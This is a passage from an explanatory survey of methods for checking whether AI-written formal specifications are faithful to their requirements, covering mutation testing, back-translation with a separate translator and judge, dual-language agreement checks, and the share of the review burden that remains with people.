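Missed faults could be counted in these benchmarks because a later check exposed them. Some studies of tools that write specifications, such as *SpecSyn*, ask people for ratings instead. Those ratings can't be converted into a rate of missed faults unless someone knows which specifications are wrong.

A specification can deserve a good clarity rating and still be unsafe to use. In *VeriContest*, the postcondition for finding a number in a sorted list was detailed and mostly correct, but it accepted the positions −9 and −8.

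Ratings are even less informative for tools such as *SpecSyn* that derive a specification from existing code. If the code has a bug, the specification may accurately describe the buggy behavior, and a rater who compares the two would find that they match.

### Tests and altered programs

Verification has the same weakness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave AI models a requirement and a program and asked for a specification, without revealing whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification, but some wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the bug or because the model had copied the bug into it. More elaborate prompting did not eliminate the problem.

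In the audit of CLEVER, the agents similarly noticed only about half of the flawed reference specifications when they wrote programs for them and tried to prove the programs correct. For many of the flawed specifications they missed, they produced a valid proof that a program met the specification.

A better check is to find out whether the specification rejects outputs that are known to be wrong. Xie and colleagues did this in four steps:

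1. They ran a correct program on many valid inputs and recorded the outputs.
2. They produced wrong outputs for the same inputs. An AI model wrote plausible but faulty versions of the program, other software made small changes such as swapping operators, and a third method altered the correct outputs directly.
3. They translated each postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an output.
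4. They ran the translated postconditions on the wrong outputs, about 2,250 per problem. A postcondition that accepted any of them was over-permissive.

This exposed 60 of the 854 postconditions that the software could translate. The other 152 postconditions used constructs it couldn't handle, such as unbounded quantifiers. These constructs were more common in harder problems. On one of the two contest websites, the software could not translate 5% of the postconditions for easy problems and 18% for hard ones. The method therefore leaves people with a disproportionate share of the hard cases.

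Tests also miss any fault that none of the wrong outputs reveals, and these tests did not check preconditions. In *AuXSpec*, two reviewers checked 100 AI-written specifications that had already passed tests and AI judges. They found ten errors, all in preconditions, such as missing limits on the size of the answer.

The file company could alter traces instead of programs. Starting from "approve the draft, delete the draft", software could reverse the two events, remove the approval or add a deletion of the payroll records. Running the deletion rule on these traces is easy, but some of them may be acceptable, so someone at the company has to judge each trace, or at least each kind of change. This judgment isn't needed in a programming contest when a problem has only one correct answer, because any other output is wrong.

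### Translation back into English

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares a specification with its requirement using two AI models, and needs no correct program. The first model translates the specification into English without access to the requirement. The second, the judge, compares this translation with the requirement without access to the specification.

One contract was supposed to describe a program that removes the first element of a list. The translator wrote that the result contains all elements except the last, and the judge noticed the contradiction. A model that has just read "remove the first element" might expect the contract to match and overlook the error.

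Amster and colleagues tested their tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. They or the makers of an existing benchmark created the faulty pairs by altering correct ones. They also reworded many specifications without changing their meaning, so that the judge couldn't succeed just by detecting edits. The table shows the average of the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones rejected.

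| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Separate translator and judge | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement over the second row came from fewer false alarms. The tool caught slightly more of the flawed specifications in Dafny, but in Lean it caught 88%, down from 96%. The benefit also shrank with better judges. With the strongest judge, the result of separating the two steps differed by less than a percentage point from that of a single model that had the list, though Amster and colleagues tested this only in a version where the judge also saw the specification.

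Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the share of flawed specifications that were caught by 6 to 9 percentage points, without lowering the share of good ones accepted. This resembles affirmation bias in people. A human reviewer could try the same precaution by writing down what a formula means before reading the requirement, but Amster and colleagues tested only AI models.

The method can fail when the English translation is as ambiguous as the requirement. A translator might translate (¬delete) U approve as "no deletion until there is an approval", and the company's requirement might use the same words. The judge would find a match, even though the formula requires that an approval eventually come and the company doesn't. The translator would have to state what happens if nobody ever approves to expose the difference.

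The tests were also easier than real reviews in some ways. The specifications were short, and most of the flawed ones in Isabelle and Rocq simply stated the opposite of the requirement. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier comparison, on AI-written statements labeled by hand, in which translating back did worse than showing one model both texts.

### Agreement between two formalizations

The company could also have AI formalize the same requirement several times and keep the most common result. This fails when the model tends to repeat one mistake. In one example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, eight shared the error of accepting −1 for every list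 and only five were correct, so a vote would select the wrong version.

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write specifications in two languages. Their software first collects ten draft specifications and cuts them into fragments. It uses the fragments to build two small languages that can both express the drafts but divide them up differently, so the model can't translate a formula from one language to the other just by swapping symbols. The model then formalizes the requirement ten times in each language. The software accepts a specification only if it can prove that the specification is equivalent to one in the other language.

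They tested this on two collections of programming tasks with three model settings. The table compares it with keeping the most common specification.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted specifications that passed all tests, by vote | 36–63% | 26–58% |
| Accepted specifications that passed all tests, two languages | 44–69% | 50–64% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, by vote | 73% | 49% |
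| Tasks with an accepted specification, two languages | 30% | 9% |

The second language made acceptance more reliable, but at least three in ten accepted specifications still did not pass all tests in every setting. Some of these may be correct, because the solver sometimes ran out of time. The method also accepted no specification for most tasks. Dai and colleagues used small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones would probably do better on both measures.

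Using different languages reduced shared errors only modestly. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications had the same meaning 25% of the time when they were in the same language and 22% of the time when they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

Formalizing a requirement in a second language is unlikely to help if the model misinterprets the English, because it will make the same mistake in both versions. Two formalizations of "no deletion before approval" could agree and both let one approval cover every later deletion. Disagreement between versions is more informative. In a case study by Dai and colleagues, it revealed that a task description was ambiguous.

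### What remains for a person to decide

For 13 of CLEVER's problems, Sosso and colleagues considered both the AI's specification and the reference reasonable, even though they differed. Several of these differences concerned whether a list has to keep its original order. If the description leaves such a question open, more proofs or tests can't settle it, and whoever wants the program has to choose.

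People also have to handle the cases that software flags. Suppose the company checks 1,000 specifications, 200 of them flawed, with a tool as accurate as claimcheck was on Dafny. In that test, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the flawed contracts and accepted 91.7% of the good ones.

| | Flawed | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Tool accepts | 11 | 734 |
| Tool flags | 189 | 66 |

Only 1.5% of the specifications that the tool accepts are flawed. A reviewer then has to check the 255 it flags, about three-quarters of which are flawed. If the reviewer has the final say and approves 51% of the flawed ones, as programmers did with incorrect assertions, 96 flawed specifications would be accepted, compared with the 11 that the tool missed.

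A reviewer would probably do better than that, because the tool also describes the discrepancy it found. Checking whether the company wants an agent to delete a second file on one approval is easier than discovering that the formula allows it. But claimcheck's evaluation involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often people would wrongly overrule a correct warning.
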